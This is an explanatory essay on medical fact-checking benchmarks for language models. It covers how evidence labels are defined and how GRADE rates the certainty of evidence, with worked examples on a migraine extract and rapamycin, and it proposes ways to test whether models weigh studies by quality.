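Source labels are fine for testing whether a model can read an abstract, but they cause problems when reused for another purpose. Huang and colleagues took SciFact, HealthVer and two similar benchmarks and replaced the evidence that came with each claim with a searchable collection of 30.3 million medical passages. If a model finds a better study than the original annotators had and changes its verdict because of it, its answer counts as wrong. On HealthVer, GPT-5.4's F1 for spotting false claims was only about 39%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to evidence missing from their collection, but the change in what the labels mean may also explain some of the low score.

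Patients want to know whether a claim is true, but nobody can look up a truth label. The nearest substitute is an evidence label, which records whether the available evidence supports the claim. It needs a date because new studies can overturn it. HealthFC uses evidence labels, which Vladika and colleagues date to the end of 2022.

### No studies, unclear results and no difference

The claim that there is no evidence for a treatment can mean that no studies exist, that the existing studies leave the effect uncertain, or that the studies were good enough to show the treatment makes no important difference.

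Confidence intervals help distinguish an uncertain effect from an unimportant one. Suppose a cold remedy has to shorten a cold by at least half a day to be worth taking. If the confidence interval runs from a tenth of a day shorter to two tenths longer, the trials have effectively ruled out a worthwhile benefit. If it runs from two days shorter to a day and a half longer, the remedy could be very useful or make things worse. Neither result is statistically significant. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that a conventional p-value can never count in favour of the hypothesis of no effect, only against it. Halsey suggests alternatives including confidence intervals and equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter.

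Another option is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses it to sort fertility trials that found no significant benefit. A factor below 1/3 is evidence that the treatment does nothing, while a factor near 1 means the data hardly favour either hypothesis.

Researchers often mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A sample size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the trial had 100. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the cure rates could have differed by up to 20 percentage points. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* warns reviewers about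 this mistake.

The mistake can hide treatments that probably work. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* includes a reanalysis of 130 trials with non-significant results. For 23 of the 113 outcomes that the trials reported as ratios, or 20%, there was a greater than 90% probability that the treatment was better than the control. If none of the treatments had any effect, one would expect about 8%. ("Better" here includes only slightly better, so some of these benefits may be too small to matter.)

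Systematic reviews don't always help determine the right answer. *Beyond statistical significance* searched 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found only 139 cases in which the reviewers had emphasised a meaningful difference despite a non-significant result. In about a quarter of those cases, the reviewers claimed a benefit or harm without mentioning the uncertainty. A benchmark that takes its labels from reviewers' wording may copy these errors.

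Many benchmarks also merge some of these situations into one label. HealthFC's "not enough information" covers both missing and weak studies, and CliniFact's "inconclusive" covers both a tiny trial and a large one that rules out a benefit. (MedEvidence keeps "no difference", "uncertain" and "insufficient data" apart.)

A merged label gives full marks to some wrong answers. The statement that nobody has ever tested cat's claw on people with joint disease is false, because a few small studies exist, but its verdict still matches HealthFC's label. Merging "no important difference" with "uncertain" is worse, because a patient can stop paying for a supplement that makes no difference, whereas an uncertain effect may call for a larger trial.

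Mismatched labels can also damage a benchmark when someone reuses it. The system in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) could only answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence", so its developers dropped all 383 "inconclusive" claims from CliniFact and combined the rest with some from SciFact. In the combined test, every "contradict" claim comes from SciFact and every "not enough evidence" claim comes from CliniFact. CliniFact's claims follow a template, so a model could rule out one of the three answers from the wording alone.

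How a scorer merges the labels can change whether a system looks good. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check medical claims against retrieved passages and choose between "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" and "ambiguous". To compare these verdicts with human labels, they had to merge them into "error" and "no error". On health answers that clinicians had checked, the F1 for finding errors was 35.2% when only "refuted" counted as an error and 51.1% when everything except "supported" did. On SciFact-Open, an extension of SciFact, the same change lowered F1 from 72.5% to 64.0%.

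A verdict of "no evidence" also depends on which program searches for the evidence. Huang and colleagues used the same claims and the same model as judge, and got that verdict for 26% of claims with one search program and 8% with another.

### Clinicians checking claims from Reddit

Most of these benchmarks use claims that researchers or editors have already tidied up. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how experts handle claims as people post them, using RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 Reddit posts about 24 health conditions.

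For the final version of the study, a language model extracted the population, intervention and outcome from each post. The researchers left out the comparator because people rarely mention one (their example is "Vitamin C cured my flu"). They also used a language model to filter out claims that no RCT could test. For each remaining claim, a search program retrieved ten abstracts from a database of about 800,000 trial abstracts.

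Five clinical experts then checked the claims, with access to the original posts. They rated the relevance of each abstract's population, intervention and outcome, and of the abstract as a whole. If an abstract was relevant, they recorded whether it supported the claim. They then sorted the abstracts by relevance and quality and chose one of six verdicts for the claim: "supports", "partially supports", "inconclusive", "partially refutes", "refutes" or "no relevant abstracts". They could add a second verdict based on their own clinical knowledge. Each claim took about 20 minutes on average.

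The researchers ran three rounds and revised the task after each of the first two. In the final round, five experts each judged the same five claims. Twenty of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", and all five experts gave that verdict on three of the claims.

| Judgement in the final round | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the intervention | 0.714 |
| Relevance of the population | 0.416 |
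| Relevance of the outcome | 0.200 |
| Overall relevance of the abstract | 0.155 |
| Whether the abstract supports the claim | 0.170 |
| Verdict from the abstracts | 0.124 |
| Verdict from clinical knowledge | −0.184 |

The statistic is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but for more than two raters. The experts usually agreed on whether a trial had tested the right treatment, but not on whether it was relevant overall. They agreed on their own clinical verdicts less than chance would predict.

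A kappa of 0.124 here means that two experts gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. Chance agreement was around 65%, because 80% of the verdicts were "unverifiable". Most of the agreement came from the three claims that every expert found unverifiable. On the other two claims, any two experts agreed only about a quarter of the time.

Joseph and colleagues identify four reasons why claims were unverifiable:

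- The claim has no intervention, so there is nothing for a trial to test.
- Testing the intervention would be unethical, as with smoking.
- The combination is so specific that a trial is impractical or unlikely, such as grapefruit in people who take oxcarbazepine for epilepsy.
- A trial would be possible, but the result would be of too little use to medicine for anyone to run it.

One of the five final claims came from someone with ADHD whose medication seemed to stop working for the last ten days of each menstrual cycle. A doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, but the poster was reluctant and mentioned herbs that are "proven" to help with "regulating the cycle". The experts couldn't tell whether "regulating" meant milder symptoms or no periods at all. They also thought the poster was wrong to believe the cycle affected the medication, but disagreed about whether a false premise should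 count against the claim. One commenter asked whether the herbs were even what the poster was worried about.

Another poster, in a forum for people with cystic fibrosis, had read that pineapple juice was good for sinus trouble because it reduces inflammation. The post gives no time frame. Joseph and colleagues suggest that even if the poster meant relief within a few days, which would make the claim false, experts could still label it differently. One might call it a small inaccuracy, because the juice may help a little in the longer run, and another might call it a harmful falsehood. Joseph and colleagues conclude that verdicts are inherently subjective. But these two experts would agree that the claim is false and disagree only about how much that matters, and a benchmark could ask about truth and harm separately.

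An example from an earlier round suggests that leaving out the comparator was a mistake. The claim was that prednisone, a steroid, reduces kidney inflammation in lupus. Some experts decided that the abstracts at least partially supported the claim, and another decided that they partially refuted it. One expert found no relevant abstracts, because every group in every trial had taken prednisone and so no trial had compared taking it with not taking it. That expert seems to have been right about what the trials could show. Joseph and colleagues responded to such disagreements by giving the experts the population, intervention and outcome, but without the comparator these would not have settled this one.

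### Whether a dialogue should replace the verdict

Joseph and colleagues conclude that fact-checking should be a dialogue. Their proposed system, which they have not built or tested, would ask the poster what "regulating" means, look for evidence during the conversation, and steer the poster towards a related question that researchers have studied. If there is no such question, it would decline to give a verdict. They point out that the experts often accepted each other's written explanations while disagreeing about the label.

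The herb post is a good argument for their view. A correct verdict on whether herbs regulate periods would not help the poster solve the problem with the medication, and might reinforce a false belief about what caused the problem.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Five claims are too few to show how often people post things that nobody can verify. Even if they were a random sample, finding three unverifiable claims out of five would be compatible with a true share of about 15% to 95%. All five came from forums about just two conditions, ADHD and cystic fibrosis.

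The restriction to trial abstracts matters even more. Three of the five claims were about possible side effects, such as dandruff from Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug. Researchers are more likely to report these in observational studies, case reports or the full text of a trial than in its abstract. The experts saw none of those sources, nor any systematic reviews. They also depended on an automatic search that wasn't very good. In a comparison on five test claims, the best search methods retrieved abstracts with an average overall relevance of about 1.7, on a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (relevant). "No relevant abstracts" therefore means that these ten abstracts didn't help, and a proper search might have found something.

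Medizin Transparent, the portal behind HealthFC, also works largely from questions the public sends in. Its staff define each question precisely before they search for studies. They reached a definite verdict on 327 of the 750 claims, or 44%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the portal can choose which questions to take on, but it suggests that ordinary people's questions often have answers once someone makes them precise.

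Benchmark developers can also write precise claims themselves. SciFact's annotators did roughly this, and their kappa was far higher than the one for verdicts in the Reddit study. But such claims are less realistic. A model that can judge a claim with a stated dose, comparator and time may still be unable to work out what a worried person on Reddit is asking, and a benchmark of precise claims doesn't test that ability.

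Even in a dialogue, once the poster has explained that they want relief within a few days, the system has to tell them whether pineapple juice will provide it, and its answer can be wrong. Joseph and colleagues seem to be right about how a product should respond to a vague post, but a benchmark can still have right answers. Developers could show a model the vague post and score whether it asks for the missing detail, then supply the detail and score the verdict. For some claims, the right verdict will be that no relevant studies exist, but a developer would need to search many more than ten abstracts before using that label.

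## How the quality of medical evidence is graded

To set an evidence label, a benchmark's developers have to decide how much each study should count. Medical reviewers have worked on this problem for decades. Early on, they ranked studies by design, in a hierarchy that textbooks usually show as a pyramid. Most reviewers now use GRADE, which a group of methodologists introduced in 2004. According to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), more than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

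### Why some studies count for more

Several studies found that people with pancreatic cancer had drunk more coffee than people without it, and that the risk rose with the amount of coffee. The actual cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee than other people, and the more they smoked, the more coffee they drank. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the apparent effect. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

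Random assignment addresses confounding, but in small trials chance can still produce large differences between groups. Suppose that a drug has no effect, that half of all patients recover without it, and that a trial has 20 people in each group. The recovery rates of the two groups will differ by 20 percentage points or more in about 27% of such trials.

Selective reporting can mislead even a reader who looks only at large randomised trials. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone reading the journals would have found 48 trials that seemed positive and 3 that didn't, although the FDA's split was 38 to 36. A language model that learns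 from journal articles, or searches them, has the same skewed sample.

### The pyramid

Versions of the pyramid differ in detail, but most have roughly these levels, from the least trusted to the most:

1. Reasoning about mechanisms, and experiments on cells and animals
2. Case reports and case series, which describe treated patients without a comparison group
3. Case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't and look back at what each group took or did
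4. Cohort studies, which follow people who take a treatment and people who don't
5. RCTs
6. Systematic reviews of RCTs

Each step up the evidence hierarchy tends to remove a source of error. A cohort study adds the comparison group that a case series lacks, a trial removes most confounding, and a systematic review makes it harder to pick a convenient trial and ignore the rest.

The pyramid ranks study designs, but a good design doesn't guarantee a good study. Taken literally, the pyramid puts a systematic review of three badly run trials above a single excellent trial with 20,000 patients. GRADE keeps the preference for randomisation but treats it as a starting point for rating the evidence.

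### One outcome at a time

Under GRADE, reviewers rate a body of evidence, not a single study or a treatment. A body of evidence is all the studies of one comparison that measured one outcome. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights.

| Outcome | Result with stockings | Certainty | Reason for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clots without symptoms | 1 per 1,000 low-risk passengers instead of 10 | High | None |
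| Clots in surface veins | 6 per 1,000 instead of 13, but the interval runs from 2 to 15 | Moderate | The interval includes no difference |
| Swelling | 4.7 points lower on a 10-point scale | Low | Nobody had validated the scale, and there was no blinding |

Nobody in the trials had a deep vein clot with symptoms, so the reviewers could not estimate the effect of stockings on such clots. A benchmark item worded only as "compression stockings help on long flights" could have any of these grades.

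Reviewers also have to say what they are certain about. Since 2017, GRADE's developers have defined certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range, as Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues explain in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*. The threshold can be no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. Reviewers can therefore have high certainty that a treatment makes little or no difference.

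The same trials can receive different grades depending on the threshold reviewers set for an important effect. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52. If the threshold is 5 deaths prevented per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it. If the threshold is 10, part of the interval lies below it, and the reviewers should lower the certainty of the evidence by one level.

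### Where the rating starts, and what lowers it

Evidence from RCTs starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low because confounding may remain after adjustment. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in observational studies, may start that evidence at high, but should then normally lower it two levels for the lack of randomisation, which also brings it to low. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The lowest possible rating is "very low".

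*Risk of bias*, one of five kinds of problem, covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting doctors foresee which treatment the next patient would get, not blinding people to the treatment given, or losing track of many patients. In another review of steroids for pneumonia, patients given steroids left hospital 1.0 day sooner in three trials at low risk of bias, but 4.4 days sooner in six trials at high risk. The reviewers used only the better trials and did not lower the rating. Guyatt and colleagues would have had them pool all the trials and lower the rating by one level if most of the evidence had come from flawed trials.

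*Inconsistency* means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Disagreement is less of a problem when differences between patients explain it, because reviewers can then rate the groups separately. For example, surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck helps patients who have symptoms and a severe narrowing, but appears to harm patients with a slight narrowing and no symptoms.

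*Indirectness* is a mismatch between the population, intervention, comparator or outcome (PICO) in the question and those in the studies. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. In kidney failure, for example, they would lower the certainty rating by two levels if the trials measured calcium and phosphate levels instead of broken bones, but perhaps by only one if the trials measured bone density. A poorly chosen comparator also makes evidence indirect. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with 20 mg a day of haloperidol, well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs' side effects look better than they were.

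*Imprecision* usually means that the confidence interval crosses the threshold. In a review of steroid doses for vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), the lower dose led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues recommend rating the evidence down two levels in this case because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

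*Publication bias* is the hardest problem to judge, because the evidence for it is missing by definition. Reviewers look for a shortage of small studies with disappointing results. They should also be suspicious when all the trials are small and company-funded. For example, 11 company-sponsored trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, each with between 40 and 234 people, together suggest large benefits.

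### What raises it

Reviewers may also raise the rating of observational evidence by one level if well-conducted studies find that a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. They do this because few confounders are strong enough to produce such effects. Studies of bicycle helmets found that the odds of a head injury were 69% lower with a helmet, and Schünemann and colleagues would call this moderate-certainty evidence.

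Reviewers can also raise the rating of the evidence when there is a dose-response gradient, meaning that more of the treatment brings more of the effect. The coffee studies had such a gradient too, so reviewers should first check whether a confounder could rise with the dose.

The last reason applies when any remaining bias would work against the result. A drug related to the diabetes drug metformin caused lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, so doctors suspected that metformin did too. They would have been quick to report cases among patients on metformin, yet very large observational studies found no association. Schünemann and colleagues consider this moderate- or even high-certainty evidence that normal doses of metformin don't cause lactic acidosis.

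This third reason is missing from Core GRADE, a simplified version of the system that the BMJ published in seven parts in 2025. Several of GRADE's developers helped write it, but it is an independent proposal that the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed. The group's *What is GRADE?* discourages "modified GRADE approaches" in general. According to Cochrane, an official GRADE Book is due to fully replace the old GRADE Handbook by the end of 2026. Core GRADE and standard GRADE agree on the starting levels and the five reasons to lower a rating, so the choice between them should rarely change a benchmark's labels. Developers who use GRADE should still say which version they followed.

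### A worked example

Suppose three trials compare a herbal extract with no treatment in people who get occasional migraines. Each trial has 30 people per group, and the outcome is having at least one migraine in the following month. Across the trials, 45 of the 90 untreated people have a migraine, compared with 30 of the 90 who take the extract.

The relative risk is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.95. Out of every 100 people, 17 fewer have a migraine, with an interval of 27 fewer to 2 fewer. Suppose also that patients would take the extract only if at least 10 fewer people per 100 had a migraine.

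| Step | Judgement | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The studies are RCTs | High |
| Risk of bias | Everyone knew who was taking the extract, and patients reported their own migraines: down one | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | The trials found 13, 17 and 20 fewer per 100: no change | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatment and outcome match the question: no change | Moderate |
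| Imprecision | The interval includes benefits smaller than 10 per 100: down one | Low |
| Publication bias | The researchers registered the trials, and nothing suggests that others are missing: no change | Low |

The result is statistically significant, so a rule like CliniFact's, which counts any p-value below 0.05 as evidence, would treat the claim as established, even though the evidence has low certainty under GRADE.

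Reviewers would still lower the rating if they used no effect as the threshold. The interval excludes no effect, but a reduction of a third is suspiciously large for a randomised trial, so Core GRADE has reviewers check whether the trials together include as many people as one properly planned trial would. A trial designed to detect a 25% reduction here would need nearly 500 people, and these trials together have 180.

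Small changes to the example would change the grade. If the extract's manufacturer had paid for all three trials, reviewers might suspect publication bias and lower the grade to very low. If the outcome had been death, the lack of blinding would matter much less, because knowing who took the extract can hardly affect whether an assessor records a death.

### Certainty is not a recommendation

GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. At high certainty, reviewers write that a treatment improves an outcome. At moderate certainty, they write that it "likely" does, and at low certainty that it "may". At very low certainty, they write that they are very uncertain whether it does. The statement that the migraine extract "may have an important benefit" uses the low-certainty wording.

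The quality of the evidence doesn't by itself determine whether a patient should take the extract. Panels that write guidelines also classify their recommendations as strong or weak. According to *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011), that strength depends on the balance of desirable and undesirable consequences as well as on the quality of the evidence. For example, if large trials showed with high certainty that a drug shortens a cold by an hour, hardly anyone would strongly recommend it, because the benefit is so small.

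A strong recommendation can rest on indirect evidence. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and WHO recommended them. The virus then changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much worse at neutralising the new variants. Nobody had run trials against those variants. The WHO panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence, and strongly recommended against the drugs. A benchmark that labelled this recommendation "high-certainty evidence of no benefit" would misrepresent the evidence.

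### Does weekly rapamycin prolong healthy life?

Rapamycin is a good test of the grading system because the case for it is plausible. The drug inhibits mTORC1, a group of proteins that helps regulate ageing. Eating less also inhibits mTORC1 and prolongs life in many species. Several independent laboratories have found that rapamycin makes mice live longer, including mice of both sexes, mice of mixed genetic stock, and mice already old when treatment began.

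The evidence that rapamycin can lengthen the lives of laboratory mice is strong, but the size of the effect varies widely. *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation* reports that maximum lifespan rose by 9% in males and 14% in females in the first experiments. *A Review of Telomere Attrition in Cancer and Aging* cites one study in which three months of treatment late in life raised remaining life expectancy by up to 60%, and another in which late treatment had no effect.

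Mouse experiments are indirect evidence about people. The standard GRADE guidance gives starting levels of certainty only for trials and observational studies, so reviewers have to treat the mouse experiments as trials in the wrong population. Guyatt and colleagues call reasoning from basic research "less secure" than direct evidence, and cite hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for COVID-19 as examples of what misplaced enthusiasm for indirect evidence can lead to.

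The most relevant human trial is probably PEARL, which tested weekly doses for 48 weeks. Moel and colleagues found no effect on the main outcome, visceral fat (p = 0.94). Women on 10 mg gained more lean mass than those on placebo, but the confidence interval was wide (0.9 to 11.5 percentage points). They also reported less pain.

Other human studies used a different drug, were shorter, or had no random assignment. Lamming describes two randomised trials of drugs that act on the same pathway in people aged 65 and over. Six weeks of low-dose everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, improved their response to a flu vaccine, and in the second trial the treated groups also had fewer infections. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* reports that an eight-week trial of 1 mg of rapamycin a day in people aged 70 to 95 found no significant improvement in most metabolic measures.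 It also describes a study of 333 people who were already taking rapamycin to try to live longer. They reported better health and less COVID-19, but they had chosen the drug themselves and knew they were taking it.

The table applies GRADE to this evidence. Another reviewer might reasonably differ by a level.

| Claim and evidence | Starts at | Reasons to go down | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg a week increases lean mass in healthy older women (PEARL) | High | Imprecision, two levels | Low |
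| Weekly rapamycin gives people more years of healthy life (PEARL and the everolimus trials) | High | Indirectness, two levels; imprecision, at least one | Very low |
| The same claim (333 existing users) | Low | Risk of bias, at least one level | Very low |

The lean-mass result goes down two levels because the two groups included only 23 women, and Core GRADE's rule of thumb calls for 800 people. Strictly, one could go lower. Moel and colleagues excluded the 11 people who dropped out of PEARL from the analysis. All the researchers work for AgelessRx, whose online medical platform recruited the participants. For body composition alone, they also ran 16 tests, covering four measures in each sex at two time points. One would expect about one significant result by chance. They got three, but two of those were the lean-mass result in the same group of women at 24 and 48 weeks.

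Moel and colleagues suggest that finding any benefit in so few people is unexpected and may therefore strengthen the case for rapamycin. This seems backwards, because only a large estimated effect can reach significance in a very small trial. Significant results from such trials therefore tend to be exaggerated, and a higher share of them are flukes than in larger trials.

The claim about years of healthy life goes down two levels for indirectness because the trials didn't measure healthy years. They measured fat, muscle and vaccine responses over weeks or months, and it is a guess whether a change in any of these would mean more healthy years.

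Weak findings can look stronger each time someone repeats them. *The Mechanistic Target of Rapamycin (mTOR) Pathway*, a review article, describes PEARL's results as seeming to "confirm hopes" that drugs can ease some of the problems of ageing. The passage lists the gains in lean mass, pain, general health and emotional well-being, but not the null result for visceral fat. Emotional well-being improved by 5.2 points among people on 5 mg of rapamycin, but it also improved by 4.3 points among people on placebo. A model that retrieved only the review would have little indication of the placebo group's improvement.

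"Very low certainty" means that the true effect of rapamycin could easily be a large benefit, nothing, or harm, so none of this makes it likely that the drug is ineffective.

### Objections to the hierarchy

Some of the strongest criticism of the pyramid comes from people who use GRADE. *New Evidence Pyramid* (Murad et al., 2016) made two changes to it. It replaced the straight lines between the levels with wavy ones, because a good cohort study can be more trustworthy than a poor trial. It also took systematic reviews off the top and made them a lens for viewing the other studies, because a review can't be better than the studies in it. Both changes fit GRADE well, and Murad also co-wrote Core GRADE.

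Several philosophers go further and question whether randomisation deserves its special status. John Worrall points out that random assignment doesn't guarantee balanced groups in any particular trial, because there are countless possible confounders and some will differ by chance. His best-known example is ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Doctors had reported that survival rose from roughly 20% to 80% when they began to use it. Researchers still ran randomised trials, and babies died on the older treatment. Worrall argues that the earlier evidence was good enough.

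The general point about balance is weaker than it sounds, because a confidence interval already allows for chance imbalances. The ECMO case is harder to dismiss. Reviewers using GRADE can raise the rating for an effect that large, and Guyatt and colleagues accept that some treatments, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock, work so obviously that they need no formal study. But they also say that comparisons with past patients are almost always at high risk of bias, so a reviewer applying today's rules in 1985 might well have asked for a trial.

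Nancy Cartwright objects that a well-run trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it, but not that it will work for anyone else. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie discuss a Tennessee trial in which smaller classes improved pupils' results. California then cut class sizes across the state and saw little benefit, apparently because it lacked the extra teachers and classrooms this required.

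GRADE considers whether trial results apply to other patients under indirectness, but Guyatt and colleagues say that differences in age, ethnicity or other illnesses usually don't justify lowering the rating, because such differences rarely change a treatment's relative effect. That is probably a sensible default for drugs, but it seems riskier for treatments that depend on who delivers them. Guyatt and colleagues note that researchers described cardiac rehabilitation so poorly that hospitals offered something quite different from what the trials had tested.

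Jacob Stegenga disputes the placement of meta-analyses at the top of evidence hierarchies. *Is Meta-Analysis the Platinum Standard of Evidence?* (2011) argues that reviewers make so many choices about which studies to include and how to weigh them that different teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same treatment. *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) argues that no ranking of methods can replace an assessment of all the evidence, including evidence about mechanisms.

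GRADE's defenders can accept most of this. They claim only to have made judgement visible, since reviewers have to give a reason for every change of level. Mechanisms also matter in practice. Laboratory evidence was enough to make a WHO panel abandon COVID-19 antibodies that had succeeded in randomised trials. But supporters of rapamycin use mechanisms to establish a benefit, which is harder than undermining one, as the antibody tests did, because many drugs with a convincing mechanism turn out not to help patients.

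A reader responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) wrote that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of examining them. This is a criticism of GRADE's users, but a benchmark developer who copies a published grade risks making the same mistake.

### Do raters agree?

GRADE depends on judgement, so trained raters should at least tend to agree. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of research methods rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single pair of raters rose from 0.27 to 0.72 for the members and from 0.31 to 0.66 for the students.

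Agreement was less encouraging in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, where two reviewers independently rated 51 outcomes from one review. Their kappa was only 0.44 for the overall grade, with 0.84 for inconsistency, 0.41 for risk of bias and 0.18 for imprecision. They agreed about directness in only 41% of cases, because one of them judged everything to be direct.

The studies used different raters and different material, so the gap between their results has no single obvious explanation. Mustafa and colleagues include many of GRADE's developers, who had good reason to want a favourable result, and their raters had just done two training exercises together. On the other hand, two reviewers are a very small sample, and one unusual reviewer can lower the kappa. The comparison with overall impressions is more useful because it suggests that GRADE makes raters more consistent, though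 still far from perfectly so.

Core GRADE may make imprecision easier to judge consistently, since comparing an interval with a stated threshold leaves less room for interpretation. Risk of bias looks harder to judge consistently. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that used different cutoffs for calling a study "high risk", with one requiring a single serious flaw, another two and the third three. They consider a cutoff of one or two reasonable and three questionable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

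### What an AI answer should have to do

Developers sometimes want to score whether a model's answer adheres to an evidence hierarchy. If that meant preferring whichever study sits higher on the pyramid, a model would get credit for trusting a bad trial over a good cohort study. A better definition is that an answer adheres to the hierarchy if it rests on the most trustworthy evidence available for the outcome in question, and is as confident as that evidence justifies. In practice, this means that:

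- When good human trials exist, the answer relies on them, and doesn't let a mechanism, an animal study or one convenient trial override them without a good reason.
- When they don't exist, the answer says what kind of evidence there is instead. It doesn't refuse to answer, since Guyatt and colleagues consider even very low-certainty evidence better than none.
- The wording matches the certainty, so that "may help" and "helps" mean different things.
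- If the evidence is weak, the answer gives the main reason, such as a surrogate outcome or a handful of patients.
- Any advice about whether to take the treatment is separate from the statement about how good the evidence is.

A benchmark should accept any GRADE level that a careful reading of the rules supports, because one competent reviewer may rate evidence "low" and another "moderate". An answer that rates the evidence on rapamycin and healthy lifespan "high" should lose points, because no careful reading supports that rating. Answers also don't need to use GRADE's vocabulary. "Nobody has tested this in people for long enough to know" is clearer to most readers than "very low certainty due to indirectness".

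Fuellen, Kulaga and colleagues (2024) give an example to try this on in *Validation Requirements for AI-based Intervention-Evaluation in Aging and Longevity Research and Practice*. In April 2024 they used the search service Perplexity to ask Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo whether a moderately overweight man of 50 should take 5 mg of rapamycin a week. Claude's answer was cautious in many ways, and said that the long-term risks in people were unknown and that the man should consult a doctor. But it also said that the evidence, taken together, suggested modest fat loss, better immune function and "general health/longevity benefits via periodic mTOR inhibition and autophagy".

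By the definition above, this answer is well worded but has a poor basis. It presents a longevity benefit based on mouse studies and mechanisms alongside an immune benefit with some support from human trials, and a reader couldn't tell which one had the human evidence. (PEARL's null result for visceral fat came out a year later, so the answer could not have included it.) Fuellen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader, and it gave Claude's answer the top mark for correctness.

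Fuellen and colleagues propose eight requirements for such answers, including correctness, attention to causes and toxicity, and an emphasis on results that relate to known mechanisms of ageing. Adding these requirements to the question improved some of the marks. But none of the eight covers how certain the evidence is, and the emphasis on mechanisms could make the problem worse. A better answer to the man's question would say that rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, that no trial has tested whether it gives people more healthy years, and that the few small human trials measured other outcomes, with mixed results.

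## Testing whether models weigh evidence by its quality

A model can reach the right verdict on a treatment by remembering a published review's conclusion, by reading one relevant study correctly, or by comparing several studies and giving the weak ones less weight. Only the third method is weighing evidence, and an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

Suppose a small unblinded trial finds that a new drug shortens hospital stays, while a large blinded trial finds that it doesn't. A model that concludes the drug probably doesn't help may have given more weight to the better trial, but it may also have drawn on a guideline from its training data or favoured whichever study came last.

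A developer can separate these explanations by writing two versions of the item. In the second version, the large blinded trial finds the benefit and the small one doesn't, and nothing else changes. A model that weighs quality should reverse its answer, while one that only counts studies will answer both versions the same way. Using an invented drug name prevents the model from answering from memory, and a separate question about blinding shows whether it read the designs correctly. If the model gets credit only when it answers both versions correctly, it can't score by giving the same answer every time.

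Most published tests don't go this far, and mix weighing with recall or reading.

### Questions without the studies

For *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o write roughly 21,000 questions and answers from Cochrane abstracts, American Heart Association (AHA) recommendations and longer narrative guidelines. In the main test, the models saw only the question. The table shows the results for the 8,530 Cochrane abstracts. The last column uses the label counts Wang and Chen report, except for the random guess.

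| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Score without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment work? (yes, no, no evidence) | 60.3% | 67.8% | 60.6% (always "yes") |
| Do trials and observational studies disagree? | 57.0% | 59.1% | 65.0% (always "no") |
| How good is the evidence? (five levels) | 32.1% | 38.8% | 20% (random guess) |

GPT-5 therefore beat a program that always says "yes" by only seven points, and lost to one that always says there is no disagreement.

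The same problem affects the comparison between sources. GPT-4o-mini scored 94% on the AHA recommendations, which Wang and Chen attribute to their clear structure. But all 158 of its errors were on recommendations labeled "yes", and it never wrongly said "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would have done at least as well. On the narrative guidelines, it scored 56%, while always saying "yes" would have scored 83%.

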